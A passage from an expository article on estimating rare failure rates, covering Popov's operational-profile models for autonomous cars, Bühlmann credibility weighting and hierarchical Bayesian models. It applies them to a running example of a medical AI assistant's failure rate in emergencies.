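1. Update the rates. Every condition saw only clean miles, so every expected rate falls. In condition 1 it goes from 2/301 to 2/428.
2. Update the shares. Condition 1 had 10 of the 100 miles in the starting tally and now has 137 of 600, so its expected share more than doubles.
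3. Multiply each expected share by the matching expected rate, and add up the results.

| Condition | Expected share, before | Expected share, after | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before | Accidents per 1,000 miles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22.8% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 22.2% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 24.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 17.7% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
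| All driving | 100% | 100% | 2.29 | 2.45 |

The predicted accident rate rises by 7%, to 2.45, after a perfect record. The change in shares alone would have raised it to 3.06, and the change in rates alone would have lowered it to 1.95. The clean miles lowered the rate in every condition, yet the average rose, which is the reverse of what happened in the assistant's spring and autumn table.

The black-box model does not account for the change in the mix of conditions, so its prediction can only improve after a clean record. Popov's prior gives a 41% probability that the true rate is below 2 per 1,000 miles. After the 500 clean miles, that probability rises to 56% in the black-box model and falls to 36% in the white-box model. Popov also criticizes conservative Bayesian inference, a method that requires only a few prior beliefs from the assessor, because it too uses a single rate.

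Popov also considers a case with two accidents, one each in conditions 1 and 2, and reports that the black-box prediction is still more optimistic than the prior. This appears to be a mistake, because his table lists the same black-box probabilities for two accidents as for none. The prior implies about 1.1 accidents in 500 miles, so observing two should make the prediction more pessimistic than the prior. By a rough recalculation, the black-box rate should be about 2.5 accidents per 1,000 miles and the white-box rate about 3.2, both higher than the prior rate.

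The main result still holds, but whether the prediction should rise depends on why the cars were in condition 1. If ordinary owners drove those miles, the record is evidence that people use the cars on more dangerous roads than the company assumed, and a higher prediction is right. But if the company sent its test drivers there because the roads are dangerous, the miles are not evidence of how customers will drive. The shares should then stay as they were, and the prediction should fall to 1.95. Popov's procedure adds every mile to the shares, so a company that deliberately tested the hardest condition would get a worse prediction as a result. For the same reason, the assistant's maker should leave hand-picked emergencies out of its operational profile.

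The result also depends on how confident the assessor was in the original shares. Popov's starting tally counts as only 100 miles, so 500 new miles outweigh it. If it counted as 10,000 miles in the same proportions, the prediction would fall to about 1.98. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) object to using a single Dirichlet prior when the usage log is short, and instead give each share as an interval. If m of M logged uses fall in a condition, its expected share runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight of the prior. A condition that has never appeared in the log can therefore still have a share above zero.

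Popov could not apply his method to data from real cars. Public databases record many accidents, but he found no database that also records the miles driven in each condition, which the calculation requires.

### If the conditions share a cause of failure

Popov assumes that the five accident rates are independent, so evidence about one condition doesn't change the estimates for the others. He concedes that this is a strong assumption. One fault, such as a camera that misjudges distance, could cause accidents in several conditions. In the black-box model, at the opposite extreme, an accident-free mile in any condition counts as evidence of the car's safety in every condition.

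He relaxes the assumption in a companion paper, *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (2025). There he links the five rates with a Gaussian copula, which makes them correlated without changing their individual distributions, and simulates 200,000 sets of rates at each level of correlation. The expected overall rate stays the same, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on correlation. But with the prior distributions and fixed shares, a correlation of 0.9 multiplies the variance of the overall rate by about four, since the rates now tend to be high or low together. Very high and very low overall rates both become more likely. At correlations of 0.1 or 0.2 the difference is small.

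An assessor who wrongly assumes that failure rates in different conditions are independent will understate the chance that the car is much more dangerous than expected. If the rates share a cause, evidence from one condition should also change beliefs about the others. Popov's simulation leaves this out, because it updates each rate using only the miles driven in that condition and adds the correlation afterwards.

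Tunctürk and colleagues used a hierarchical model, in which results from one condition affect the estimate for another. They tested three language models that read official hazard statements for chemicals. On substances with a single statement, none of the three failed in about 20 runs each. On substances with several statements, they failed in 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs. The upper estimates of their failure rates in the single-statement condition were 7.6%, 11.5% and 13.7%, respectively. Because the models' single-statement results were nearly identical, almost all of the difference between these estimates came from failures on substances with several statements. The calculation assumes that every run is independent, but the single-statement runs covered only two substances, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than these figures suggest.

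### One car's roads and the whole fleet's record

The dynamic method in Popov's companion paper estimates shares and rates separately. Each car estimates its shares from its own driving and takes the accident rate in each condition from the whole fleet. A single car's data quickly show where its owner drives, but would take a very long time to show how dangerous each kind of road is.

In the same 500 accident-free miles, the first car drove 7 of its 100 miles in condition 1 and the third car drove 45. Using the fleet's rates, the expected accident rate is about 1.9 per 1,000 miles for the first car and 2.6 for the third. The company's average of 2.45 describes neither car well. An estimate from the third car's record alone would be higher, at 3.0, because its 45 accident-free miles in condition 1 are weaker evidence than the fleet's 127. Popov suggests that a company could use such figures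 to warn only the owners whose driving has become too risky, instead of recalling every car, as it might today.

The hospital could estimate the assistant's average failure rate in the same way, by weighting the maker's rate for each condition by that condition's share of the hospital's own conversations. It would have to assume that its emergencies are no harder than the ones the maker graded. Because emergencies make up a fifth of its use, most of the uncertainty in its average would come from the rate measured on the maker's 200 graded emergencies.

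Popov's method can also predict the accident rate in a region where the cars have never driven, if the company can estimate the mix of conditions there. He points out that this works less well when the region has conditions the fleet has never driven in. A company that has only tested its cars in mild climates, for example, has no accident rate for polar roads to put into the average.

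## Bühlmann credibility weighting

To predict its own failure rate, the hospital needs a rate for emergencies, and the only direct evidence is the maker's 200 graded conversations. Credibility weighting, a method from insurance, estimates the rate in a class with a short record by mixing that record with the record of a wider group:

estimate = Z × (the class's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the wider group's rate)

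The credibility weight, Z, lies between 0 and 1. For the assistant, the two rates being weighted might be the 1% observed in emergencies (2 failures in 200) and the 0.1% observed overall. Insurers have used two quite different rules for setting Z, and the later one, which Hans Bühlmann published in 1967, is the basis of most modern work.

### The older rule of full credibility

American insurers met the problem in workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work. An insurer might charge carpentry firms a standard price and then find that one firm has far more accidents than the others. Adjusting a customer's price to its own claims is called experience rating. Whitney, in *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), thought the problem arose only in workers' compensation and a few similar types of insurance. Albert Mowbray had asked in 1914 how large a payroll a firm needed before its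 own record was dependable. According to *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, a textbook chapter, Whitney introduced the weighted average for firms with smaller payrolls.

Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, explain how insurers answer Mowbray's question. The insurer picks a tolerance k and a probability P, and asks how many claims a class must expect before the observed number will fall within k of the expected number with probability P. If claims arrive independently at a steady rate, an expected count of n₀ has a standard deviation of √n₀, which leads to

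n₀ = (y/k)²,

where y is the number of standard deviations either side of the mean that cover a share P of a normal distribution. The common choice of P = 90% and k = 5% gives y = 1.645 and n₀ = 1,082 claims. A class with at least that many claims has "full credibility", or Z = 1. A class with fewer has Z = √(claims/1,082).

Each failure by the assistant counts as a claim. With 2 emergency failures, the weight is 0.043 and the estimated failure rate is 0.14%. Even if the assistant fails in 1% of emergencies, full credibility would require about 108,000 emergencies, or 541 years at 200 a year. A record with no failures gets no weight, however long it is, because this version of the rule bases the weight on the number of failures, not the number of conversations.

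The threshold in Mahler and Dean's table ranges from 18 claims to more than 151,000, depending on P and k, and they concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Weights that depend on the observed number of claims also bias the estimate. *Credibility Counting the Cost* gives the example of a class that is equally likely to have 20 or 30 claims, where the estimate from a wider group is 25, the correct average. If the threshold is 100 claims, the weighted estimates average 25.25 because the higher count gets more weight.

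### Deriving the weight

Bühlmann's *Experience Rating and Credibility* describes the classical actuary's task as finding one common rate for a homogeneous group. Bühlmann wanted a method that did not require sorting customers into homogeneous classes first. His method uses the size of the differences between classes to set the credibility weight Z.

This derivation follows Dean's *Topics in Credibility Theory* (2005), with failures in place of insurance losses. Each class of conversations has its own true failure rate, r. Across classes, these rates have mean μ and variance V, the between-class variance. A conversation scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so within a class the score has variance r(1 − r). The within-class variance, W, is the average of r(1 − r) over all classes.

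Suppose someone observes a failure rate of x in n conversations from one class and wants to estimate the class's true failure rate, r, with a formula of the form a + bx. The best a and b minimise the expected squared error, E[(a + bx − r)²], averaged over the classes and over chance within each class.

1. Split the error into b(x − r) and a − (1 − b)r. The first part comes from chance in the observed rate, and the second would remain even if x were exactly right.
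2. Square the sum and take the average. The cross term vanishes, because within any class x is right on average. What remains is b²W/n + E[(a − (1 − b)r)²].
3. Choose a. Only the second term contains it, and that term is smallest when a = (1 − b)μ, where it equals (1 − b)²V.
4. Choose b. The total is now b²W/n + (1 − b)²V. Setting its derivative to zero gives bW/n = (1 − b)V, so b = V/(V + W/n).

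Since a = (1 − b)μ, the result is a weighted average of x and μ, and b is the credibility weight. Multiplying top and bottom by n/V gives

Z = n/(n + K), with K = W/V.

K is the credibility constant, the number of conversations at which the class's own record and the wider group get equal weight. The estimate also equals (failures + Kμ)/(n + K), which is the failure rate the class would have if its record included K more conversations with the group's failure rate.

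The derivation considers only formulas that are linear in x. Herzog (1989) shows in *Credibility* that Bühlmann's estimates are the best linear approximations to full Bayesian ones, and that the two can differ. In his example, a die determines whether a customer makes a claim, and a spinner sets its size at $2 or $14. The customer's die and spinner are each chosen at random from a pair, and the average cost per period is $2. If the customer claims $2 in the first period, the linear estimate for the next period stays at $2 because the observation equals the average. The Bayesian estimate rises to $2.29 because any claim is evidence for the die that produces more claims. For failures counted out of n conversations, the two estimates agree exactly if the class rates follow a beta distribution, according to the textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, originally by Dean.

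### Two failures or none in 200 emergencies

If each conversation either fails or doesn't, W equals μ(1 − μ) − V. So once the maker has taken 0.1% as the group's rate, μ, it only has to choose V, or equivalently its square root, the standard deviation of the class rates.

| Standard deviation of class rates | K | Z for 200 conversations | Estimate with 2 failures | Estimate with 0 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
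| 0 | infinite | 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.001 | 998 | 0.17 | 0.25% | 0.083% |
| 0.003 | 110 | 0.65 | 0.68% | 0.035% |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.96 | 0.96% | 0.0043% |

With 2 failures, the more the classes differ, the less weight the million ordinary conversations get and the closer the estimate comes to the 1% observed in emergencies, as one would hope.

When no failures have been observed, the estimated failure rate falls as the assumed differences between conditions grow. This is awkward because someone who worries that emergencies are unlike ordinary use will naturally choose a large standard deviation for those differences, which lowers the estimate about twentyfold.

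The reason is that the average rate stays at 0.1%. The standard deviation would be 0.001 if half the classes failed in 0.2% of conversations and the other half never failed. It would be about 0.01 if 1% of classes failed in 10% of conversations and the other 99% never failed. In the second case, a failing class has less than one chance in a billion of completing 200 conversations without a failure, so a class with a clean record almost certainly never fails.

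People who say that emergencies may be very different usually mean that they may be much worse, which is a belief about the average as well as the spread. If the maker took 1% as the average failure rate for classes like emergencies, with a standard deviation of 0.01, K would be 98 and a clean record would give an estimate of 0.33%. Changing V alone could not produce this estimate, because with no failures the estimate is (1 − Z)μ, which can never exceed the group's rate.

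### The credibility estimate and the 1.5% bound

For the same 200 clean conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1.49%, about 18 times the estimate of 0.083% and nearly 350 times the estimate of 0.0043%.

The bound is a limit based on the 200 conversations alone, whereas the credibility estimate minimizes the average squared error across all the classes. Small errors on many safe classes can therefore offset a large error on a dangerous one.

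If the assistant really fails in 0.5% of emergencies, it still has a 37% chance of handling 200 without a failure. The maker would then report 0.083%, a sixth of the true rate, or 0.0043%, less than a hundredth of it. An insurer with thousands of customers can tolerate errors like these because overcharging some customers offsets undercharging others, but slightly overestimating the failure rate for sunburn does not help a patient with an overdose.

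### Estimating how much classes differ

So far the standard deviation has been an assumption, but insurers usually estimate it by comparing many classes. The records are rarely of equal length, and in 1970 Bühlmann and Erwin Straub published a version of the model for unequal exposure. If a class has exposure m₁ in the first period, m₂ in the second and so on, each period's rate has the same mean but a variance of W divided by that period's exposure. The best summary of the class's record is then its average rate weighted by exposure, and the credibility weight is

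Z = m/(m + K),

where m is the class's total exposure. With K = 998, a class with 200,000 conversations has a weight of 0.995, so the wider group hardly affects its estimate.

Dean gives estimators for both variances. In these formulas, class i has Nᵢ periods of data, with exposure mᵢⱼ and rate xᵢⱼ in period j. Its total exposure is mᵢ and its average rate is xᵢ. The R classes together have total exposure m and overall rate x.

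W = Σ mᵢⱼ(xᵢⱼ − xᵢ)² / Σ(Nᵢ − 1)

V = [Σ mᵢ(xᵢ − x)² − (R − 1)W] / (m − Σmᵢ²/m)

The second formula subtracts (R − 1)W because observed rates vary more than true ones. Even if every class had the same true rate, chance would make their observed rates differ, and (R − 1)W is the amount of variation to expect from chance.

In Dean's example, one carpentry contractor's insured trucks had 7 claims in 7 vehicle-years, and another's had 3 claims in 9. The formulas give W = 0.367, V = 0.176 and K = 2.09, so the contractors' own records get weights of 0.77 and 0.81. If Dean instead assumes, with the same data, that claims follow a Poisson distribution, W equals the average claim rate, K rises to 4.37, and the weights fall to 0.62 and 0.67.

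The estimate of V is much shakier when failures are rare. Suppose the maker has graded 200 conversations in each of five urgent conditions and found three failures in total, so the average rate is 0.3%. The way those three failures happen to fall determines K:

| Failures in the five conditions | K | Z | Estimate for a condition with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 99 | 0.67 | 0.10% |
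| 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 592 | 0.25 | 0.22% |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | infinite | 0 | 0.30% |

In the last row, the five records differ by less than chance alone would produce, so the estimate of V is negative. Dean's study note recommends replacing it with zero and treating the classes as alike. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* says instead that the method cannot supply a weight in this case. This stricter view seems better for safety work, since three failures in a thousand conversations cannot show that five conditions are equally dangerous.

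The maker in the running example has only two classes, the million conversations and the 200 emergencies. With 0, 1 and 2 emergency failures, the formulas give estimates of 0.10%, 0.31% and 0.90%, which avoids the tenfold jump that Akaike's criterion gave at the second failure. But V is then estimated from a single difference between two rates, so the 2 failures that set the emergency rate also determine most of the weight it gets. A company with crash records from many cities, such as the robotaxi operator Waymo, has many more rates to compare when estimating V.

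Dean also points out that the formula for Z minimises the expected squared error only if W and V are the true values, not estimates. He adds that a reasonable value of K usually serves about as well as the most precise one. That holds for moderate errors in K. Halving K from 998 to 499 moves the zero-failure estimate only from 0.083% to 0.071%. But if the evidence is consistent with both a K of 9 and a K of 998, the choice between them matters a great deal.

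### The complement of credibility

Actuaries call 1 − Z the complement of credibility, and they often use the same name for the rate that receives this weight. When Z is 0.17, that rate gets 83% of the weight. The maker therefore has to choose a reference class for that rate too, and the credibility formula does not help with that choice.

Boor, in *The Complement of Credibility*, shows that the accuracy of the complement matters as much as the accuracy of the class's own data. If the two have typical errors s₁ and s₂, with correlation ρ between the errors, the best weighted average has an expected squared error of

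s₁²s₂²(1 − ρ²) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂).

Swapping s₁ and s₂ leaves this unchanged. Boor lists six qualities to look for in a complement:

- It predicts the class's future rate accurately.
- It is unbiased.
- Its errors are independent of the errors in the class's own data.
- The data are available.
- It is easy to compute.
- It has a relationship to the class that the actuary can explain.

The overall rate of 0.1% is available and easy to compute, but it is likely to be biased. Boor notes that an actuary who uses a larger group's average should expect the class's true average to differ from it by an unknown amount. In one of his examples, a class of customers costs $50 per unit of exposure, similar customers cost $55, and the insurer's whole business costs $68. The $68 figure has the least random variation, but Boor chooses $55 because it should be less biased.

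The errors in the two rates may not be independent either. If the same lenient clinician graded the emergencies and the ordinary conversations, both rates will be too low, and averaging them won't correct that. Boor (1992), in *Credibility Based on Accuracy*, finds that each estimator's best weight is proportional to its accuracy, less the extent to which both make the same errors.

When no good complement exists, actuaries sometimes build one. To set a fire insurance rate for picture-framing shops, Boor suggests starting with the rate for art shops and adding 10% of the difference between the lumberyard and art shop rates, to allow for the sawdust. Boor also describes Harwayne's method, which takes data on the same class from other states and adjusts for the overall difference in costs between states. The assistant's maker could do something similar with an earlier version. If that version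 failed in 0.2% of all conversations and 2% of emergencies, and the current one fails in 0.1% of all conversations on the same mix of topics, the adjusted complement for emergencies is 1%. With Z still at 0.17, a clean record gives an estimate of 0.83%, ten times the estimate based on ordinary use.

The choice of average for the wider group also affects the estimate. In the derivation, μ is an average over classes, but the 0.1% is an average over conversations, so common conditions dominate it. Dean recommends weighting each class in proportion to its Z, for the unrelated reason that the premiums then add up to the right total. For the assistant with 2 emergency failures and K = 998, this weighting raises the complement from 0.1% to 0.23% and the estimate from 0.25% to 0.36%.

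American actuaries have a professional standard for these choices, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Credibility Procedures* (2013). It requires the outside data to resemble the class in characteristics such as the frequency and severity of claims. Actuaries should not use data that fail this test and can't be adjusted to meet it. Under the standard, they should also consider whether parts of either data set are unrepresentative of the whole. Much is left to their professional judgement, including when to disclose the method.

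A maker who followed this standard would have trouble justifying the million conversations as a complement. Most concern problems where a wrong answer does little harm, and emergencies are studied separately because they may differ in both frequency and severity. Any group's rate can go into the formula for Z, even one an actuary would have to reject.

### Where the assumptions fail for emergencies

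Bühlmann's model treats the class as a random draw from all the classes, so it assumes the classes are exchangeable. Emergencies don't fit this assumption well, because the maker singled them out as dangerous. If they are also harder for the assistant, μ is too low for this class, and only a large Z can keep it from pulling the estimate down. Grouping emergencies with other urgent conditions would make exchangeability more plausible but would leave fewer conversations for estimating the group's rate.

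The model also assumes that the true rate stays the same over time. Dean calls this a major assumption that is easily violated, since young drivers improve and businesses introduce safety measures. AI systems can change faster. If the maker replaced the underlying language model halfway through the year, only about 100 of the 200 graded emergencies would involve the current assistant, and with K = 998 their weight would fall from 0.17 to 0.09. The ordinary record would also be partly out of date.

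Conversations within a class may not be independent, either. Dean warns that a large customer often does not behave like a collection of small independent ones, in which case it should get less credibility than the formula gives. If test scenarios are so clustered that the 200 emergencies provide only as much information as 105 independent ones, Z falls to about 0.10. With 2 failures, the estimate drops from 0.25% to 0.19%, so the maker's poor test design makes the assistant look safer.

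Squared error has another drawback when rates differ widely. Dean observes that an error of $2 counts the same for a price of $100 as for a price of 10 cents, and suggests using logarithms so that relative errors count instead. This doesn't work directly for a class with no failures, because zero has no logarithm.

Squared error also penalizes underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally. For emergencies, an underestimate is usually worse, because a hospital may rely on an assistant it should have restricted. Suppose each percentage point of underestimation is 19 times as bad as a point of overestimation. The best single figure is then the 95th percentile of the posterior distribution for the rate, not its mean. If the class rates follow a beta distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001, that percentile after 200 clean conversations is about 0.25%, three times the credibility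 estimate.

With a standard deviation of 0.01, the 95th percentile is about 0.001%, lower than the credibility estimate of 0.0043%. Nearly all the probability is then on classes that almost never fail, and a small chance of a very bad class raises the mean but not the percentile. A heavier penalty for underestimates therefore gives little protection if the maker started from the wrong distribution of class rates.

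## Hierarchical models

The last two percentiles, 0.25% and 0.001%, came from the same 200 clean conversations and differ only in how much the analyst assumed failure rates vary between classes. A hierarchical model treats that variation as unknown. It uses many possible values, weighted by how well each fits the records, to produce a probability distribution for each class's failure rate instead of a single figure.

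### Building the beta-binomial model

The usual version for counts is the beta-binomial model. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, set it out for the number of correct answers on each task. With failures in place of correct answers, it goes as follows:

1. The assistant fails in y of the n conversations in a class. Given the class's true failure rate, r, the conversations are independent, so y has a binomial distribution.
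2. Each class has its own r, which comes from a beta distribution with mean μ and strength K, or Beta(μK, (1 − μ)K). A large K means that the class rates lie close to μ, and a small K lets them differ widely.
3. All the classes share the same μ and K, so the record in one class affects the estimates for the others.
4. Nobody knows μ or K, so the analyst gives each of them a prior.

The second step depends on exchangeability. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) uses Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem that the members of an infinite exchangeable sequence behave like independent draws from one distribution that is itself uncertain. An analyst with no prior reason to expect more failures in one class than in another can therefore use a shared distribution. The theorem also implies that members of the sequence can't be negatively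 correlated, so a shared distribution would be the wrong model if training had improved the assistant's answers about overdoses at the expense of its answers about chest pain.

Suppose for now that μ and K are fixed. After y failures in n conversations, the posterior for r is Beta(μK + y, (1 − μ)K + n − y), and its mean is

(y + μK)/(n + K),

which is the credibility estimate, with K as the credibility constant. The rest of the posterior is new information. With μ = 0.1%, K = 998 and 200 clean conversations, the mean is 0.083%, but the median is only 0.058%. The distribution is skewed: the rate is probably below the estimate, with a small chance that it is several times higher. With 2 failures, the 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 0.60%.

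### With few classes, the prior on the spread decides

In practice K isn't fixed, and the records may contain very little information about it. For the maker's five urgent conditions, with 200 graded conversations each and 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 failures, Dean's formula gave K = 592. The table compares four other values, holding μ at the observed average of 0.3%. The likelihood columns give the probability of the observed counts relative to their probability at K = 1,000. The 50-condition column repeats the pattern ten times.

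| K | Likelihood, 5 conditions | Likelihood, 50 conditions | Estimate with 0 failures | Estimate with 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.97% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.008 | 0.10% | 0.77% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.25% | 0.42% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.29% | 0.31% |

Data from five conditions make K = 10 look unlikely but can barely distinguish 100 from 10,000, and over that range the estimate for the worst condition changes by a factor of 2.5. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the prior. With equal prior probabilities on the four values of K, the estimate for the worst condition is 0.47%. Putting 80% of the prior on the two smaller values raises it to 0.60%, and putting 80% on the two larger values lowers it to 0.40%. Data from 50 conditions would all but exclude K = 100 but still couldn't separate 1,000 from 10,000.

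Uncertainty about K matters even more for the upper tail. If the analyst fixes K at 1,000, the worst condition's true failure rate has a 0.7% chance of exceeding 1%. Averaging over the four values of K, with equal prior probabilities, raises that chance to about 7%. Nearly all of the increase comes from K = 100, which the data do not rule out but which an insurer would ignore by using only the best estimate of K.

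A prior that looks vague can strongly favor a small spread. Longjohn and colleagues give the two beta parameters, μK and (1 − μ)K, independent exponential priors with a mean of 10,000 each, to allow a wide range of values. But K is the sum of the two, and under these priors it has only about a 0.5% chance of being below 1,000. The data will outweigh these priors when accuracies differ a lot between tasks. The data on the five urgent conditions could not, so the model would give all five nearly the same failure rate.

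Longjohn and colleagues also give a simulated example where a strong prior changes the conclusion. Models A and B are evaluated on three tests with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. They score the same on the two long tests, but on the short one A gets 100 right and B gets 115. B's true advantage on the short test is 2.5 percentage points. A method that uses only the data gives a 95% interval for the average difference that includes zero. The hierarchical model's result correctly favors B, but its priors already put B 2.5 points ahead and count as about 4,000 extra questions per test, so the 200 real questions get a weight of about 5%.

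Hierarchical models benefit greatly from having many classes. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) treats each question as a class and uses five attempts at each to predict how a model would do over 60. The method fits a beta distribution, or a mixture of several, to the success rates of all the questions. Its average error was 1.4 percentage points on 3,600 science questions, compared with 13.7 for a calculation that treats each question's observed success rate as its true rate. On mathematics sets with 30 to 53 questions, the method's error was 4.8 to 6.6 points, though the sets also differ in difficulty and in the models tested, so their size may not explain the whole gap. Once a question had as many attempts as the prediction required, direct counting was more accurate.

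### Reporting a range of answers

Since the data can't determine K, an analyst might report the results for every plausible prior. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do this in their model for language models. An assessor gives intervals for the parameters of the priors on μ and K, and the model returns the lowest and highest results those intervals allow. For example, an assessor might expect success rates of 80% to 90% and be as confident as someone who had seen 30 to 100 earlier results.

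They tested it on simulated data with four classes, 100 to 1,000 tasks in each, and a true overall success rate of 58.6%. Given the correct operational profile, a standard hierarchical model estimated 57.5%. The range model gave 57.4% to 58.2%, with an outer 90% interval of 54.5% to 61.0%. So the choice of prior moved the central estimate by less than a point, and chance in the sample mattered much more. (In a second test with more data, two of the reported ranges for the median lie outside their own 90% intervals. That is impossible, so the second test is hard to interpret.)

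The choice of prior matters far more when failures are rare and there are few classes. If K can range from 100 to 10,000, the estimate for the worst urgent condition runs from 0.31% to 0.77%. As with credibility weighting, a small K raises the estimate for a class with failures but lowers it for a class with none, so a cautious assessor needs both ends of the range.

### Shrinking toward a prediction

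Statisticians call the pull toward the group's average shrinkage. The overall average is a poor target for emergencies, for the same reason that it is a poor complement of credibility. The Fay–Herriot model, which Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 for estimating incomes in small places, shrinks each class toward a prediction from its features instead. For the assistant, the features might be severity, difficulty or the length of the conversation. The estimate for a class is

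γ × (the class's own rate) + (1 − γ) × (the predicted rate), with γ = σ²/(σ² + d).

Here d is the variance due to chance in the class's observed rate, and σ² is the variance of the true rates around their predictions. If the features predict well, σ² is small and the prediction gets more weight.

Suppose the maker has graded many conditions and finds that failures rise with severity, giving a predicted rate of 0.8% for emergencies. If the emergency record has a weight of 0.17, as before, 200 clean conversations give an estimate of 0.67%, eight times the estimate from shrinking toward 0.1%. The prediction could still be badly wrong if emergencies are more severe than anything else in the data, because the maker would be extending the trend beyond the cases that established it.

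Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, measured how much each part of this approach contributes. They already knew how Microsoft's phi-4 model had performed on each of 9,324 benchmark questions in 34 task types. In each of 100 trials, they sampled about 27 questions per task type, estimated phi-4's accuracy on each type, and compared the estimates with the true figures. Their best predictor was historical difficulty, the share of earlier models that had answered a question correctly.

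| Method | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Each task type's own sample | 8.2 |
| Shrink toward the overall average | 8.0 |
| Shrink toward a prediction from historical difficulty | 6.7 |
| Also correct each sample for having drawn easy or hard questions | 6.1 |
| Also pool more among task types from the same benchmark | 5.9 |

Shrinking toward the average achieved almost nothing by itself, and most of the improvement came from information about the classes. It is also hard to tell in advance which predictor will help. Kawano and colleagues tried two weaker predictors, the answers of a mathematics model and those of a small general-purpose model, which were about equally good at predicting phi-4's result on a single question. As class-level predictors in the third row of the table, the mathematics model's answers gave an error of 7.8 points and the general-purpose model's gave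 7.2.

Their second study used 68,371 AI responses that users had rated for satisfaction from 1 to 100, divided into 63 classes. A small language model predicted every rating, for about six dollars in total. With about 108 ratings sampled per class, their best method reduced the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5. In the quarter of classes with the least data, it narrowed the intervals from 15 points to 7.

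None of these outcomes was rare, and the standard Fay–Herriot model breaks down when failures are rare. It treats each class's rate as normally distributed, with a variance estimated from the sample. In a class with no failures, that variance estimate is zero, so γ is 1 and the estimated failure rate is exactly zero, with no uncertainty. When calculating errors, Kawano and colleagues drop any class whose sampled grades all agree. That is reasonable for 34 task types where such agreement is uncommon, but doing the same for the assistant would remove the emergencies.

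### HiBayES

A regression that models the counts directly avoids this problem. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes software for such models built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The software models the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of effects. It groups repeated attempts by question, questions by topic, and topics by broader domain, so a low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for another. The output is a full posterior distribution, which is useful for safety thresholds. If a developer has promised to act once a model answers 25% of dangerous questions correctly, the posterior gives the probability that the model's true rate is above 25%, so scores of 24.9% and 25.1% lead to nearly the same conclusion.

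Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical models even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. That may be fine when a model succeeds about half the time. But an assistant that fails in 1% of emergencies has an 82% chance of handling 20 of them without failing, and the estimate of its failure rate in emergencies would then come almost entirely from other classes.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares models from the HiBayES package with three simpler methods. In tests of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that an estimate is accurate, because an estimate that ignored a class's own record would also stay the same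 as that record grew.

### The worst class and limited translation

Safety assessors can object that shrinkage makes the most dangerous class look safer. Suppose one urgent condition has a true failure rate of 2%. On average, 200 conversations would produce four failures, and with μ = 0.3% and K = 1,000 the average estimate would be 0.58%, less than a third of the true rate.

Some shrinkage is still right, because the worst observed failure rate among several classes is usually partly due to chance. If all five conditions had a true failure rate of 0.3%, the chance that at least one would show 2 or more failures in 200 conversations, a rate of at least 1%, would be 48%. Treating every observed 1% as the true rate would raise many false alarms.

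In 1971 and 1972, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed a compromise they called limited translation. The analyst computes the shrunken estimate as usual but caps its distance from the class's own rate at a set number of standard errors. Most estimates move less than that, so the cap affects only the outliers.

The loss from capping how far shrinkage can move an estimate is easiest to calculate when both the errors and the true rates are normally distributed. In that case, a cap of one standard error loses at most 15% of the reduction in average squared error that shrinkage would otherwise achieve. It also keeps each class's expected squared error to at most twice that of its unadjusted rate, whereas without a cap there is no limit. A cap of half a standard error lowers that limit to 1.25 times but can lose as much as 42% of the reduction.

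The cap is less reassuring when failures are rare. The condition with 2 failures in 200 has an observed rate of 1% and a standard error of 0.70 percentage points, so a cap of one standard error would allow any estimate down to 0.30%. The shrunken estimate of 0.42% is above that limit, so the cap doesn't change it. The analyst could instead calculate the standard error from the group's average rate, which gives 0.39 points and raises the estimate to 0.61%. The average estimate across the five conditions would then be 0.34%, slightly above the 0.30% observed, which seems acceptable for the extra caution. But no cap can help with a dangerous class that happens to have no observed failures, because a cap only keeps the estimate close to the observed rate.

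### When graders see a biased sample

All these models assume that the graded conversations are a random sample of their class. Often they aren't, because the conversations that reach a human grader tend to be the ones that led to a complaint or an automatic flag.

Kawano and colleagues tested the effect on their satisfaction data. Users had rated several responses at a time and chosen one, and the chosen responses scored 81.7 on average, against 54.1 for the rest. The researchers sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of chosen ones, then analysed the results as if the sample were random. The estimates were biased, and a larger sample did not reduce the bias. It only narrowed the 95% intervals around the wrong value, so they contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. The language model's predictions couldn't correct the bias, because they scored chosen and rejected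 responses only about 5 points apart, while the users' own ratings differed by about 28.

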